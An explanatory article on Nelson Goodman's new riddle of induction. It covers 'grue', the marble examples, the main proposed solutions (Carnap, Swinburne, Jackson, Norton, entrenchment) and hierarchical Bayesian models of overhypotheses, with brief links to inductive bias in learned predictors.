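# Goodman's new riddle of induction and grue-like concepts in learned predictors

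## What is the new riddle of induction?

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which predictions a body of evidence supports. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed it in a short journal article in 1946 and gave it its familiar form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction here means inference from examined cases to unexamined ones. For example, every emerald so far was green, so the next one will be green too. Goodman showed that the conclusion depends on the words used to describe the evidence. His invented word "grue" is true of every emerald examined so far, just as "green" is, but it leads to a different prediction about the emeralds still to come. Scorzato (2025) writes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no solution has won wide acceptance and that many philosophers doubt there is one.

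A *predicate* is a word or phrase, such as "is green", that is true of some things and false of others. Its *extension* is the class of things it is true of. To *project* a regularity is to extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. A predicate or hypothesis is *projectible* if its observed instances support its unobserved ones. Nearly everyone agrees that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and the riddle is to explain why.

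### From Hume's problem to Goodman's

The old riddle comes from David Hume, who asked in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. He wrote that if this expectation came from reason, it would depend on the principle that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Induction* sets out the resulting dilemma. Deduction cannot prove the principle, because the principle could be false without contradiction. Induction cannot support it either, because inferring that the principle will keep holding from the fact that it has held so far already assumes the principle. Hume concluded that people form these expectations through custom, not argument.

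Goodman thought that Hume was basically right and that the demand for a guarantee was a mistake. He compared induction with deduction. People justify a deductive inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they can justify the rules only by showing that they agree with the inferences people accept. People drop a rule if it permits an inference they will not accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not give up. Goodman admitted that this is a circle but called it a virtuous one, as Speaks (2006) quotes him in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. John Rawls later named the procedure "reflective equilibrium".

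Goodman held that the same treatment is all that induction needs or can get. A prediction is justified if it follows valid rules of induction, and the rules are valid if they accurately describe accepted inductive practice. So the task is to find and state the rules, not to establish whether the predictions will come true. Scorzato makes the same distinction. For him, the new riddle is to explain why some conjectures count as legitimate and others, equally supported by the data, do not. He finds failure to solve this riddle more disturbing than failure to solve Hume's problem, since it would mean that people cannot explain their own assumptions.

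The riddle remains even if one objects to Goodman's justification of induction on the grounds that a widely accepted practice can still be bad. Many gamblers, for example, expect red after a long run of black. Someone who wants a stronger justification still has to say which inferences it should cover, and for that they need the rules.

### The marbles of 1946

In the early 1940s several logicians, including Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap, were trying to write such rules. They wanted a formal definition of confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Goodman (1946) addressed *A Query on Confirmation* to them. In his example, someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE day (8 May 1945, the end of the war in Europe), and every marble is red. We would expect the hundredth to be red too. Goodman then calls a marble "S" if it is red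 and drawn on or before VE day, or not red and drawn later. All ninety-nine marbles are S, so on the theories of Hempel, Carnap and their colleagues, they confirm that the hundredth will be S. But the hundredth is drawn after VE day, so to be S it must not be red.

The problem arises even when the definition mentions no date. Goodman pointed out that "S" could just as well mean "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100", where the numbers are only names for the marbles and don't indicate their order.

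His second example, which he credited to Hempel, concerns the *degree* of confirmation. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, an observer should surely be very confident that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If the record lists the tosses one at a time, however, the theory that Hempel had worked out with Paul Oppenheim uses only the frequency of each colour, and it gives the prediction a degree of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, which is about 15 per cent. If the record lists the tosses in groups of three, all thirty-two groups have the same pattern, and the prediction gets a degree of 1. The same observations therefore confirm the same prediction to different degrees, depending on how they are described.

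Goodman thought that adding the order of the tosses, which the first record left out, would not save the theory. Suppose the ninety-six colours had come in no order at all. If one treats the whole run as a single pattern, the theory gives a degree of 1 to the hypothesis that the next ninety-six tosses will repeat the jumble exactly. A complete record would also include the date of each toss, so nothing could ever repeat. He concluded that people project some patterns and ignore others by criteria that "so far seem to have escaped discovery and formulation".

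### Emeralds and grue

Goodman's 1955 book replaced the marbles with emeralds. For some future time *t*, a thing is *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

Suppose a gemmologist has examined a thousand emeralds, all before *t*, and found that every one was green. For each notebook entry that reads "this emerald is green", the gemmologist could write another that reads "this emerald is grue". Because the emerald was examined before *t*, the two entries are true in exactly the same circumstances. But the gemmologist should expect different things next depending on which set of entries the inference uses.

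| | Described with "green" | Described with "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, all from before *t* | Emeralds 1 to 1,000 are green | Emeralds 1 to 1,000 are grue |
| Hypothesis | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue |
| Prediction for an emerald first examined after *t* | It will be green | It will be grue, and therefore blue |

The arguments in both columns follow the simplest rule of induction, which Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, states as "Some As are B confirms all As are B". The rule doesn't limit what B can stand for. So, as Speaks notes, either the "green" argument fails too, along with induction as a whole, or the two arguments differ in some relevant way.

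### Lawlike and accidental generalisations

Goodman distinguished *lawlike* generalisations from those that are true, if at all, only by accident. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so their form cannot explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* adds a second mark of lawlike claims, that they also hold for hypothetical cases. If the thing in my hand were copper, it would conduct electricity. But even if every man in the room is a third son, it does not follow that another man would have been one had he walked in.

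Like the claim about third sons, "All emeralds are grue" seems not to be lawlike. But this only names the difference between it and "All emeralds are green", since "lawlike" means little more than "of the sort that instances confirm". Banning predicates whose definitions mention a particular place or time, such as the room or *t*, runs into difficulty because someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs *t* to define "green". Goodman appealed instead to entrenchment, the long history of use in predictions that "green" has and "grue" lacks.

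Another of Goodman's invented terms shows how much depends on finding some restriction. Let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been a green emerald, and therefore grue. By the simple rule, this confirms that all emeroses are grue. A rose first examined after *t* is an emerose, and it is grue only if it is blue. Under the rule, then, observations of green emeralds confirm that roses first examined after *t* will be blue.

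Goodman also defined "grund", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are green and to all other things if they are round. The green emeralds examined before *t* are all grund, so they support the prediction that later ones will be round. One can build such a predicate for any prediction by using "or" to join the cases already seen to whatever one would like to predict. Philosophers call these predicates *gerrymandered*, because their extensions join cases that seem to have nothing relevant in common. An unrestricted rule that instances confirm generalisations therefore supports any prediction, which makes it useless.

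### No emerald changes colour

Some writers define grue in a way that requires or suggests a change of colour. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) has "green till y2020 and blue thereafter", which means a grue emerald has to turn blue on a certain date. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) has "green before time t or blue after time t", which suggests the same change. A grue emerald does not have to change colour under Goodman's definition. The web page *Goodman's original definition of grue*, which collects his exact wordings, notes that he always took care to include the word "examined".

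If a miner digs up an emerald before *t* and sees that it is green, the emerald is grue. After *t* it is still green, and it is still a stone that someone examined before *t*, so it is still grue. An emerald that stays in the ground until after *t* is grue only if it is blue, and it may have been blue all along. In a world where all emeralds are grue, the green ones are those that someone examined before *t*. Goodman made this point in a later book, *Problems and Projects*, where he wrote that his definition "does not require that a thing change from green to blue" to remain grue. He allowed that one can also apply the word to momentary stages of things, and that basically the same riddle then arises.

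The slip still matters because some proposed solutions work only on the colour-change version, as Chart (1997) warns in *The New Riddle of Induction*. For example, someone might answer that stones do not change colour without a cause. That is a fair reason to doubt that emeralds will turn blue at *t*, but not to doubt that the unexamined ones are already blue.

### Two curves through the same points

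Colours and invented words can make the riddle look like a trick of language. The same thing happens with numbers. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock wraps round at 12. An unknown function gives 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. What does it give at 0? The obvious guess is the straight line

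f₁(x) = x,

which gives 0. But the cubic

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits equally well. At each of the three observed points one of the brackets is zero, so the added term vanishes and f₂ agrees with f₁. At 0 the added term is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which on a nineteen-number clock is 9. The line plays the part of "green" and the cubic the part of "grue". Multiply the added term by a suitable constant and the curve will pass through any value one likes at 0 while still fitting all three observations, much as "emerose" can deliver any prediction one likes about roses.

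Ebtekar and colleagues count 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, including the line and the cubic. Exactly one nineteenth of these functions give each possible value at 0. A reasoner who began by treating every function as equally likely would therefore learn nothing about the value at 0 from the three observations, and would still give each of the nineteen possible values a probability of 1/19.

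The idea that a pattern can continue in many ways was known before 1955. Norton finds it in Hume, who observed that bread has always nourished us but need not go on doing so, and in the Victorian logician W. S. Jevons, who collected numerical patterns that hold for a while and then break. According to Norton, Goodman's new contribution is the argument that "green" and "grue" are formally on a par, so whatever favours one must favour the other.

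The problem also arises in scientific practice. Scorzato gives the example of an experimenter who asks whether the apparatus malfunctioned on a certain day. By assuming enough malfunctions, one can make almost any theory fit almost any results. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of these assumptions, yet they continue their work, so something other than the data must determine which ones they take seriously.

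A machine that learns from data faces the same choice. A *learned predictor* is a system, such as a neural network, that gets its rule for predicting by fitting data rather than from a programmer. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of predicting whether a mango will be good from its colour and softness, given the mangoes one has already tasted. Each mango is a point in a square, and a predictor marks off some region of the square as "good". Many regions include all the good mangoes tasted so far and exclude all the bad ones, but disagree about the next mango. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes the same point about weights, the numerical settings that determine a neural network's rule. A network with more weights than data has infinitely many settings that fit its training examples exactly but give different predictions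 elsewhere. The network's design and the way it is trained, including the starting values and when training stops, determine which of these settings it ends up with. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), used the name "bias" for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their fit to the training examples. The usual term now is *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit its data. The term is not a criticism, since a learner with no inductive bias would be stuck at one chance in nineteen.

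## Why can "grue" not be dismissed as an artificial word?

Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" looks odd only to people who already have the word "green". The definition mentions a time and joins two colours with an "or", but people who had started with "grue" and "bleen" could make the same complaints about "green". The word's newness is no reason to dismiss it either, since scientists coin words all the time.

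### Definitions in both directions

Leave aside everything that is neither green nor blue. That leaves four cases.

| English word | Does anyone examine the thing before *t*? | Goodman's word |
|---|---|---|
| green | yes | grue |
| blue | yes | bleen |
| green | no | bleen |
| blue | no | grue |

An English speaker can learn Goodman's words by reading the table from left to right, and someone who grew up with those words can learn English by reading it from right to left. For that person, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*. A thing is blue if it is bleen and examined before *t*, or grue and not examined before *t*. The English words now have the longer definitions, which mention a time and contain an "or".

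Norton points out that swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout Goodman's definitions turns them into definitions of "green" and "blue". The two pairs of definitions have exactly the same form, so any objection to "grue" based on the form of its definition can be made equally against "green" by a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen".

An English speaker might also object that two green emeralds, one examined before *t* and one after, are the same colour, while two such grue emeralds are not. Norton points out that the grue speaker can define her own "same" from "grue" and "bleen", using whatever rule the English speaker uses to define "same" from "green" and "blue". By her definition the two grue emeralds are the same and the two green ones differ, because one is grue and the other bleen.

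Boyce's *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes* quotes Goodman's conclusion that "qualitativeness is an entirely relative matter". Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with.

The argument works without any reference to time. In Goodman's dateless version from 1946, a marble is "S" if it is red and is not marble 100, or if it is not red and is marble 100. "Red" can be defined from "S" in the same way, since a marble is red if it is S and is not marble 100, or if it is not S and is marble 100. Whichever word we start with, the definition of the other singles out marble 100.

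*A Query on Confirmation* also considers a technical solution. Hempel, Carnap and their colleagues required the basic predicates of a language to be logically independent, so that applying one to a thing never settles whether another applies. "Red" and "S" together break this rule, because if marble 100 is S it cannot be red. No language could have both as basic predicates, so the two conflicting predictions would never appear in the same language. Goodman thought this was little help, because a language with "S" alone obeys the rule as well as a language with "red" alone, and in it the ninety-nine red marbles still support the prediction that the hundredth will not be red.

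The problem arises even without an artificial word. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Whatever is not black is not a raven". On Hempel's theory, evidence for one of two equivalent statements is evidence for the other, so a yellow cow, which is neither black nor a raven, confirms that all ravens are black. Boyce develops a remark by R. D. Rosenkrantz that emeralds fit the same pattern. The hypothesis that all emeralds not examined before *t* are blue is equivalent to "Whatever is not blue is not an emerald that went unexamined before *t*". A green emerald examined before *t* is neither blue nor an emerald that went unexamined before *t*, so it confirms the hypothesis. Rosenkrantz concluded that Goodman's paradox "does not really turn on the introduction of bizarre predicates". If he is right, excluding "grue" would not remove the problem from Hempel's theory.

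### Carnap's simple properties

Carnap answered the marble example in 1947 by appealing to the properties that words stand for, in an exchange that MacBride (2021) reconstructs in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*. Carnap called a property purely qualitative if it can be expressed without naming any particular thing, time or place, as a shade of blue can. Being position 23 is purely positional, since it consists only of such a name. The property of being red and not being position 28 is mixed. Carnap tentatively proposed that all purely qualitative properties are projectible and that purely positional ones certainly are not. He was inclined to think that mixed ones are not either. Goodman's original "S" is mixed, since it names VE day.

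Carnap saw that a speaker could hide the date behind a short word. He therefore required the basic predicates of a language to stand for simple properties, meaning properties that nobody can analyse further. "S" would need analysing, he wrote, "even if there were a simple word for it in English". He admitted that it is often hard to tell whether a property is simple, but he thought some cases were clear. People can recognise a dog without reasoning about its parts, but if pressed they can analyse what being a dog consists in, which they cannot do for a shade of blue.

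Goodman replied in the same year that he could make no sense of this. He compared asking whether a property is simple to asking whether a body is in motion, since each question can be answered only relative to something else. Carnap partly agreed. In 1948 he admitted to "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity and hoped to replace it with a relative notion.

The symmetry argument came later, in the 1955 book, and MacBride thinks it misses Carnap's original claim. It shows that one can state the conditions for applying "green" using "grue" and "bleen", but not that greenness fails to be a simple property. That seems right, since one can define "dead" as "not alive" and "alive" as "not dead" without settling whether one condition is more basic than the other. MacBride therefore finds Goodman's 1947 reply more convincing. Carnap had assumed that some properties are simple in every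 language and had offered little support beyond examples.

### Telling by looking

Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein (1960) considered how people use "green" and "grue" rather than how they define them. They imagined a Mr Grue, who has "grue" and "bleen" as his basic colour words, and asked whether he could apply them without knowing the date. A single green patch can show what green things look like at any date. A painter seems to need two patches to show what grue things look like, a green one for earlier things and a blue one for later things. If so, "grue" depends on time in a way that "green" does not, however the two words are defined.

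A defender of Goodman can answer that the test relies on an English speaker's idea of a match. Whether a painter needs one patch or two depends on which things look alike to the painter, and perhaps all grue things look alike to Mr Grue. *An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* (1981) objects that Barker and Achinstein misread the definition. It points out that Goodman's "grue" depends on whether someone examined the thing before *t*, and concludes that their arguments are irrelevant. The correction is fair, but it may not help Mr Grue much. If he is handed a green stone after *t*, he still cannot tell by looking whether it is grue, unless he has some unusual sense, because he needs to know whether anyone examined it before *t*.

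Richard Swinburne (1968) turned a similar idea into a rule. According to *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024), he called a predicate qualitative if one can find out whether it applies to a thing without knowing "its spatial or temporal relation to a particular object, event, time, or place", and locational otherwise. His rule is to project the qualitative predicate when the two kinds lead to conflicting predictions. The symmetry of the definitions does not directly undermine this rule, because people can still tell that a leaf is green without knowing the date, even if someone defines "green" in terms of "grue" and *t*.

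Thorn and Schurz object that Swinburne's rule excludes too much. Suppose a researcher asks a random sample of a large group whether they were born in France, to estimate the share for the whole group. "Born in France" is locational, since it names a place, but the inference from the sample to the group is good. Swinburne could reply that his rule only settles conflicts and that no qualitative predicate conflicts with this one. But there is always a locational rival, such as a predicate that is true of people in the sample if they were born in France and of everyone else if they were not. The rule gives no way to choose between two locational predicates, so it blocks the good inference along with the bad one.

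It also admits predicates as troublesome as "grue". Suppose a jeweller weighs each emerald in her sample so precisely that no other stone has the same weight. She then defines a predicate that lists these weights and is true of anything that has one of them or is blue. The definition mentions no date or place, and she can apply it by weighing a stone precisely and looking at its colour. Every emerald in the sample satisfies the predicate. By the simple rule of induction, the other emeralds should satisfy it too, and since none of them has a listed weight, they should be blue. The jeweller could replace "blue" with any other qualitative predicate. This example applies a recipe from Thorn and Schurz, who credit similar examples to Israel Scheffler.

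Another of their examples challenges the idea that what one can tell by looking settles the matter. Tamara has a sensor that combines colour and time and signals, without error, whether a thing is grue. She has no other way to tell colours apart, and she does not know the date. She samples some emeralds, and the sensor signals "grue" for each one. Tamara can therefore apply "grue" without knowing the date, but she needs the date to apply "green", so Swinburne's test reverses the usual status of the two words. Then someone tells her that the time is *t*. She works out that she examined all her emeralds before *t*, and hence that all of them are green. Thorn and Schurz say that she should expect the remaining emeralds to be green, just as anyone else should. If they are right, what a speaker can detect directly depends on her equipment and is a poor guide to what she should project.

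### How the emeralds got into the sample

Frank Jackson (1975) instead asked how the evidence came about. In his example, every lobster that a diner has seen on a plate was red, but this is no reason to think that lobsters in the sea are red, because the diner knows that those on the plates would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. More generally, Jackson argued that examined cases do not support a prediction about unexamined ones if we know that the examined cases would have lacked the property had nobody examined them.

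The condition fails for "grue" in the case of a green emerald that someone has examined. If nobody had examined it, it would still have been green, but an unexamined green emerald is bleen, not grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, counts Jackson's answer among the most popular answers to the riddle. On Jackson's view, "grue" is not a defective word, because any predicate can be projected when the condition holds.

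Godfrey-Smith (2003), in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology*, developed the idea as a point about sampling. Researchers know that collecting a sample can produce the result they find in it. If an ornithologist puts a ring on the leg of every bird she catches, all the birds she has examined will wear rings, but she will not conclude that other birds do. Being grue is like wearing a ring because examining a green emerald before *t* makes it grue.

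Warren notes that the two versions differ over whether the inference is blocked by what one knows about such unrealised cases (Jackson) or by what is true of them (Godfrey-Smith). Suppose a botanist doesn't know that her lamp fades the petals she examines. Jackson's condition allows her to infer that the other petals are pale, but Godfrey-Smith's does not.

Thorn and Schurz quantified the sampling point with simulations. A computer drew random samples of 100 things from a population of 10,000 and chose which things had a property G independently of which were in the sample. It ran a million cases for each possible frequency of G. The sample frequency was a good guide to the population frequency. The average error was largest when half the population had G, and even then it was just under four percentage points.

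They then defined a grue-like partner, G*. A thing is G* if it is in the sample and has G, or is outside the sample and lacks G. Suppose everything in the population has G. Then all 100 things in the sample are G*, and none of the other 9,900 are. Someone who projects G* from the sample expects the whole population to be G*, when the true figure is 1 per cent, an error of 0.99. More generally, if a share *g* of the population has G, then roughly *g* of the sample is G* and roughly 1 − *g* of the rest is. The error is therefore about

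0.99 × |2*g* − 1|.

With *g* at 0.9, this is about 0.79. It gets close to zero only when about half the population has G, and only because G and its absence are then equally common.

Jackson's condition is at best part of an answer, because the jeweller's predicate passes it. If she had left one of her emeralds out of the sample, that emerald would have weighed the same and so would still have satisfied the predicate. Thorn and Schurz accept that a condition like this is necessary, but they add separate rules for cases where a prediction conflicts with background knowledge.

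### The grue speaker runs the same argument

A grue speaker can argue the reverse about the same emerald. She agrees that someone has examined it and that it is grue. She says that it would still have been grue if nobody had examined it, and therefore blue rather than green, since unexamined grue emeralds are blue. She concludes that the greenness of the examined emeralds, like the redness of the lobsters, is a product of how people collected them, and that nobody should project it.

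The two speakers have a substantive disagreement about what colour this stone would have been if it had stayed in the ground. The English speaker says that looking at a stone doesn't change its colour, while the grue speaker says that looking at it doesn't change whether it is grue. Neither can settle this by checking emeralds before *t*, because any emerald they check becomes an examined one. The English speaker has to support her claim with general truths, such as that stones keep their colour when nobody is watching, but her evidence for those also consists of examined cases.

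Goodman had reason to expect this. On his account, people judge what would have happened in an unrealised case by relying on lawlike generalisations, and they can't tell which generalisations are lawlike until they know which predicates are projectible. Using unrealised cases to explain projectibility is therefore circular.

The simulations contain the same symmetry, since G is related to G* exactly as G* is related to G. Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that if they had programmed the computer to choose the G* things independently of the sample, G* would have been safe to project and G unsafe. They favour green on the further ground that greenness is *intrinsic*, meaning that it depends only on how a thing and its parts are, not on how the thing is related to anything else. If taking a sample doesn't change the intrinsic properties of things, the choice of sample affects which emeralds are grue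 but not which are green.

Wolfgang Freitag's related proposal runs into the same difficulty. People know that the emeralds in the sample are grue only because they know that these emeralds are green and were examined before *t*. Since nothing outside the sample was examined before *t*, Freitag holds that any projection whose evidence depends on that property is defeated. Dorst (2018), in *Bet Accepted*, replies that Freitag relies on counterfactual claims that a grue speaker would dispute, and so begs the question against her. Tamara's case is also a problem for Freitag, because she learned that her emeralds were green only by learning that she had examined them before *t*, so under Freitag's rule she should project "grue".

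Not everyone accepts that the grue speaker's argument is as good as the English speaker's. Warren considers two forms of the challenge and holds that both fail. Thorn and Schurz deny that what is intrinsic can vary from speaker to speaker, so if the grue speaker says that grue is intrinsic and green is not, she contradicts the English speaker, and one of them is mistaken. They admit that someone could doubt that green is intrinsic, but they are not trying to refute a sceptic about induction, so they think the support from common sense and science is enough.

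Goodman asked for rules that describe the inferences people accept, and the sampling reply meets that request rather well. It groups "grue" with cooked lobsters and ringed birds, which people already know not to generalize from, and explains what these cases have in common. But it doesn't help someone who has yet to decide whether an object keeps its greenness or its grueness when nobody is looking at it.

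### What the symmetry proves

The symmetry argument proves that no formal feature of the words separates "green" from "grue". That was enough to defeat the project Goodman attacked in 1946, Hempel's attempt to treat confirmation as a logical relation between sentences, like deductive consequence. Boyce records that Hempel later conceded that no purely syntactical theory, one based only on the form of sentences, could be adequate.

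A match in form between "green" and "grue" does not prove that the two predicates are alike in every respect. Norton gives the example of two flat, parallel surfaces. Every sentence about the geometry within one is equally true of the other, but they are distinct because they lie in different places in the surrounding space. Green and grue could likewise match in form and differ in fact. Norton thinks they do, because gems of the same type generally have the same colour, while no such regularity holds for grue-like properties. Anyone who is allowed to use facts of this kind has a reason to project "green" rather than "grue".

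The grue speaker can say that gems of the same type are generally alike in being grue or bleen. She can offer a counterpart to every fact the English speaker brings up, until she has rewritten all of science. Norton replies that by then she no longer disagrees with anyone. If every sentence of one science has a counterpart in the other, including the sentences about instruments and eyes, then the two are probably the same science in different notation, just as 1 inch and 2.54 centimetres are the same length in different units.

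Norton could not find a simple way to rewrite all of science with "grue", so he used a similar case. Suppose that at *t* every length and every duration doubles and every mass halves. The speed of light is a length divided by a time, and 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so its measured value is unchanged. Planck's constant, which links the energy of light to its frequency, has the units of mass times length squared divided by time, and ½ × 2² ÷ 2 is also 1. If gravity is ignored, no law of physics would reveal the change. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz would now reflect infrared at 275. But every clock would run at half speed and every prism would change to match, so people would still measure 550. Norton sees no reason to think that the emerald that "turned infrared" and the emerald that stayed green are in different conditions.

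Norton's argument leaves Goodman with a dilemma. Any facts outside the symmetry can be used to choose between the predicates, and without such facts there is probably nothing to choose between. The second half is persuasive, but it does not apply to the grue speaker of the original riddle. She uses "blue" as English speakers do and expects to dig up a blue stone, so she disagrees with them, and the argument against her needs the facts about gems. Norton grants that knowledge of these facts rests on further inductions in gemmology and chemistry. He regards this as the old problem of which patterns will continue, since gemmologists and chemists also have only examined cases to go on.

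## Does a predicate's record of past use justify projecting it?

Goodman's own answer to the riddle was *entrenchment*, a predicate's record of past projections. He used this record to state a rule that separates the inductions people accept from the ones they reject, and did not offer it as evidence that the next emerald will be green.

### The rule

The rule covers hypotheses of the form "All As are B". A hypothesis is *supported* if someone has found an A that is B. It is *violated* if someone has found an A that is not B. It is *exhausted* if the evidence already covers every A, leaving nothing to predict. Only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted remain candidates for projection. While some emeralds remain unexamined, "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both qualify.

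Two hypotheses *conflict* if they make incompatible predictions about some case. Entrenchment then works as a tiebreaker. One hypothesis *overrides* another if the two conflict and the first is much better entrenched. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, spells out the comparison: in one of the two positions, A or B, the winner must have a much better entrenched predicate than the loser, and in the other position it must have one at least as good. Goodman's three verdicts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, come to this:

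| Verdict | When a hypothesis gets it |
|---|---|
| Projectible | It is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is itself overridden |
| Unprojectible | It is unsupported, violated or exhausted, or another hypothesis overrides it |
| Nonprojectible | It is in the running and nothing overrides it, but the same is true of a hypothesis that conflicts with it |

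"All emeralds are grue" conflicts with "All emeralds are green" for every emerald that nobody examines before *t*. Both hypotheses use the predicate "emerald", but "green" is far better entrenched than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one and makes it unprojectible.

The odd predicate can also be the subject of the hypothesis. Let "emeruby" apply to emeralds examined before *t* and to rubies not examined before *t*. Every emeruby examined so far has been a green emerald, which supports "All emerubies are green" and the prediction that later rubies will be green. But this hypothesis conflicts with "All rubies are red", which has plenty of support from rubies already examined. "Red" and "green" are about equally entrenched, but "ruby" is much better entrenched than "emeruby", so the emeruby hypothesis is rejected.

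"Grund", which swaps "blue" for "round" in the definition of "grue", is a harder case. "All emeralds are grund" doesn't conflict with "All emeralds are green", because an emerald dug up after *t* could be both round and green. If every emerald so far had been square, "All emeralds are square" would override the grund hypothesis. But if emeralds so far have had all sorts of shapes, they rule out every simple hypothesis about their shape, and there may be no entrenched hypothesis left to contradict the prediction that the rest will be round.

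The rule still does not license the prediction. We can define "grare" like "grund", but with "square" in place of "round". "All emeralds are grare" has the same support and is no better or worse entrenched, but it predicts square emeralds instead of round ones. Neither hypothesis overrides the other, so both are nonprojectible. Anyone who can invent one such predicate can invent a conflicting one, so gerrymandered hypotheses tend to block one another even where no familiar hypothesis blocks them.

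### Words and the classes they pick out

A predicate becomes entrenched through use in predictions people believe, not through familiarity alone. Philosophers have written "grue" many thousands of times, but almost never to make such a prediction. Goodman also credited the record of use to the predicate's extension, writing that "not the word itself but the class it selects is what becomes entrenched".

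When a French jeweller predicts that the next emerald will be *verte*, she adds to the entrenchment of "green", because both words apply to the same things. If English speakers replaced "green" with a new word for those things, the new word would be fully entrenched from its first day. A shorter or more natural-sounding name for the grue things would be no better entrenched than "grue".

But many useful predicates pick out classes that nobody has made predictions about before. A chemist who has just made a new compound wants to infer from one sample that all samples melt at the same temperature, but "sample of this compound" has no record of past use. Goodman let such a predicate inherit entrenchment from a *parent*, a predicate that is true of the new predicate's class as a whole. Here the parent is "class of all samples of a single compound". Chemists have made many predictions about classes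 of that type, so the parent has entrenchment for the new predicate to inherit.

"Grue" can't inherit entrenchment in the same way. The well-entrenched predicate "uniform in colour" is a parent of "green" because it is true of the class of green things, but it is not true of the class of grue things, some of which are green and some blue.

### Bags of marbles

Parent predicates also let evidence about one class bear on another. Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that each holds either only red marbles or only white ones. She then draws a red marble from another bag in the stack. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of its bag, but this one seems to be strong evidence that the rest are red, because the other bags support the claim that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called a claim of this kind an *overhypothesis*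 of "All the marbles in this bag are red". Its predicates, "bagful in this stack" and "uniform in colour", are parents of "marble in this bag" and "red".

A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Compare two overhypotheses about a stack in which marbles are either red or white:

- Each bag has one colour, which is red or white with equal chance.
- The colour of each marble is a separate toss of a fair coin.

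Someone empties a bag of ten marbles, and all ten are red. The probability of this is 1/2 under the first overhypothesis and (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, under the second, so the result favours the first by 512 to 1.

She then draws a white marble from a new bag. Both overhypotheses gave this a probability of 1/2, so the draw doesn't change the odds between them. If she thought the two equally likely before opening any bags, the probability that all nine remaining marbles in the new bag are white is now about 99.8 per cent. Without the first bag it would have been about 50 per cent, so the first bag accounts for her confidence even though it contained no white marbles.

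### Learning which features to project

The calculation used two overhypotheses written down in advance. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) built a statistical model that selects from a continuous range of them. Its lower level estimates the mix of colours in each bag, and its upper level estimates two quantities, α and β, that describe bags in general. For a stack of bags containing black and white marbles, β is the average share of black marbles across the bags. α is small if each bag tends to have a single colour and large if every bag has roughly the average mix. The researchers set the third level, which holds the initial expectations about α and β, themselves.

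Suppose the first marble from a new bag is black. For given values of α and β, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1).

With β at 1/2, this is 0.75 if α is 1, about 0.99 if α is 0.02, and barely above 0.50 if α is 100. How much one marble changes the estimate therefore depends on α, which the model can estimate from other bags. Kemp and colleagues gave it ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones. After a single black marble from a new bag, its average estimate of the share of black was 0.99. A version with α and β fixed at their initial average values gave 0.75 regardless of the earlier bags.

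People make the same kind of distinction. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese man from an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated a much lower rate of obesity. The model's estimates followed the same pattern once it had data on twenty tribes that were each uniform in skin colour but had obesity rates between 10 and 40 per cent.

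Kemp and colleagues also applied the model to how children learn names. Linda Smith and colleagues had taught seventeen-month-olds the names of four invented categories, using two objects for each that had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. Eight weeks later, the children saw an object from a new category and had to pick another of the same kind from three candidates, one matching in shape, one in texture and one in colour. They chose the shape match 70 per cent of the time, although children do not normally pass this test even at nineteen months. The model also preferred the shape match after training on the same eight objects. However, children who had the same training without the names failed the test with new categories, while the model predicts that they would have passed if they had understood which objects belonged together.

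The model improves on entrenchment in one respect. Goodman's rule counts how often people have projected a class, whereas the model uses how uniform a feature has been within the categories observed so far, which looks much more like a reason to project the feature. A learner could also acquire such an overhypothesis without belonging to a community that has a history of predictions.

### Uniform in colour or in "schmolor"?

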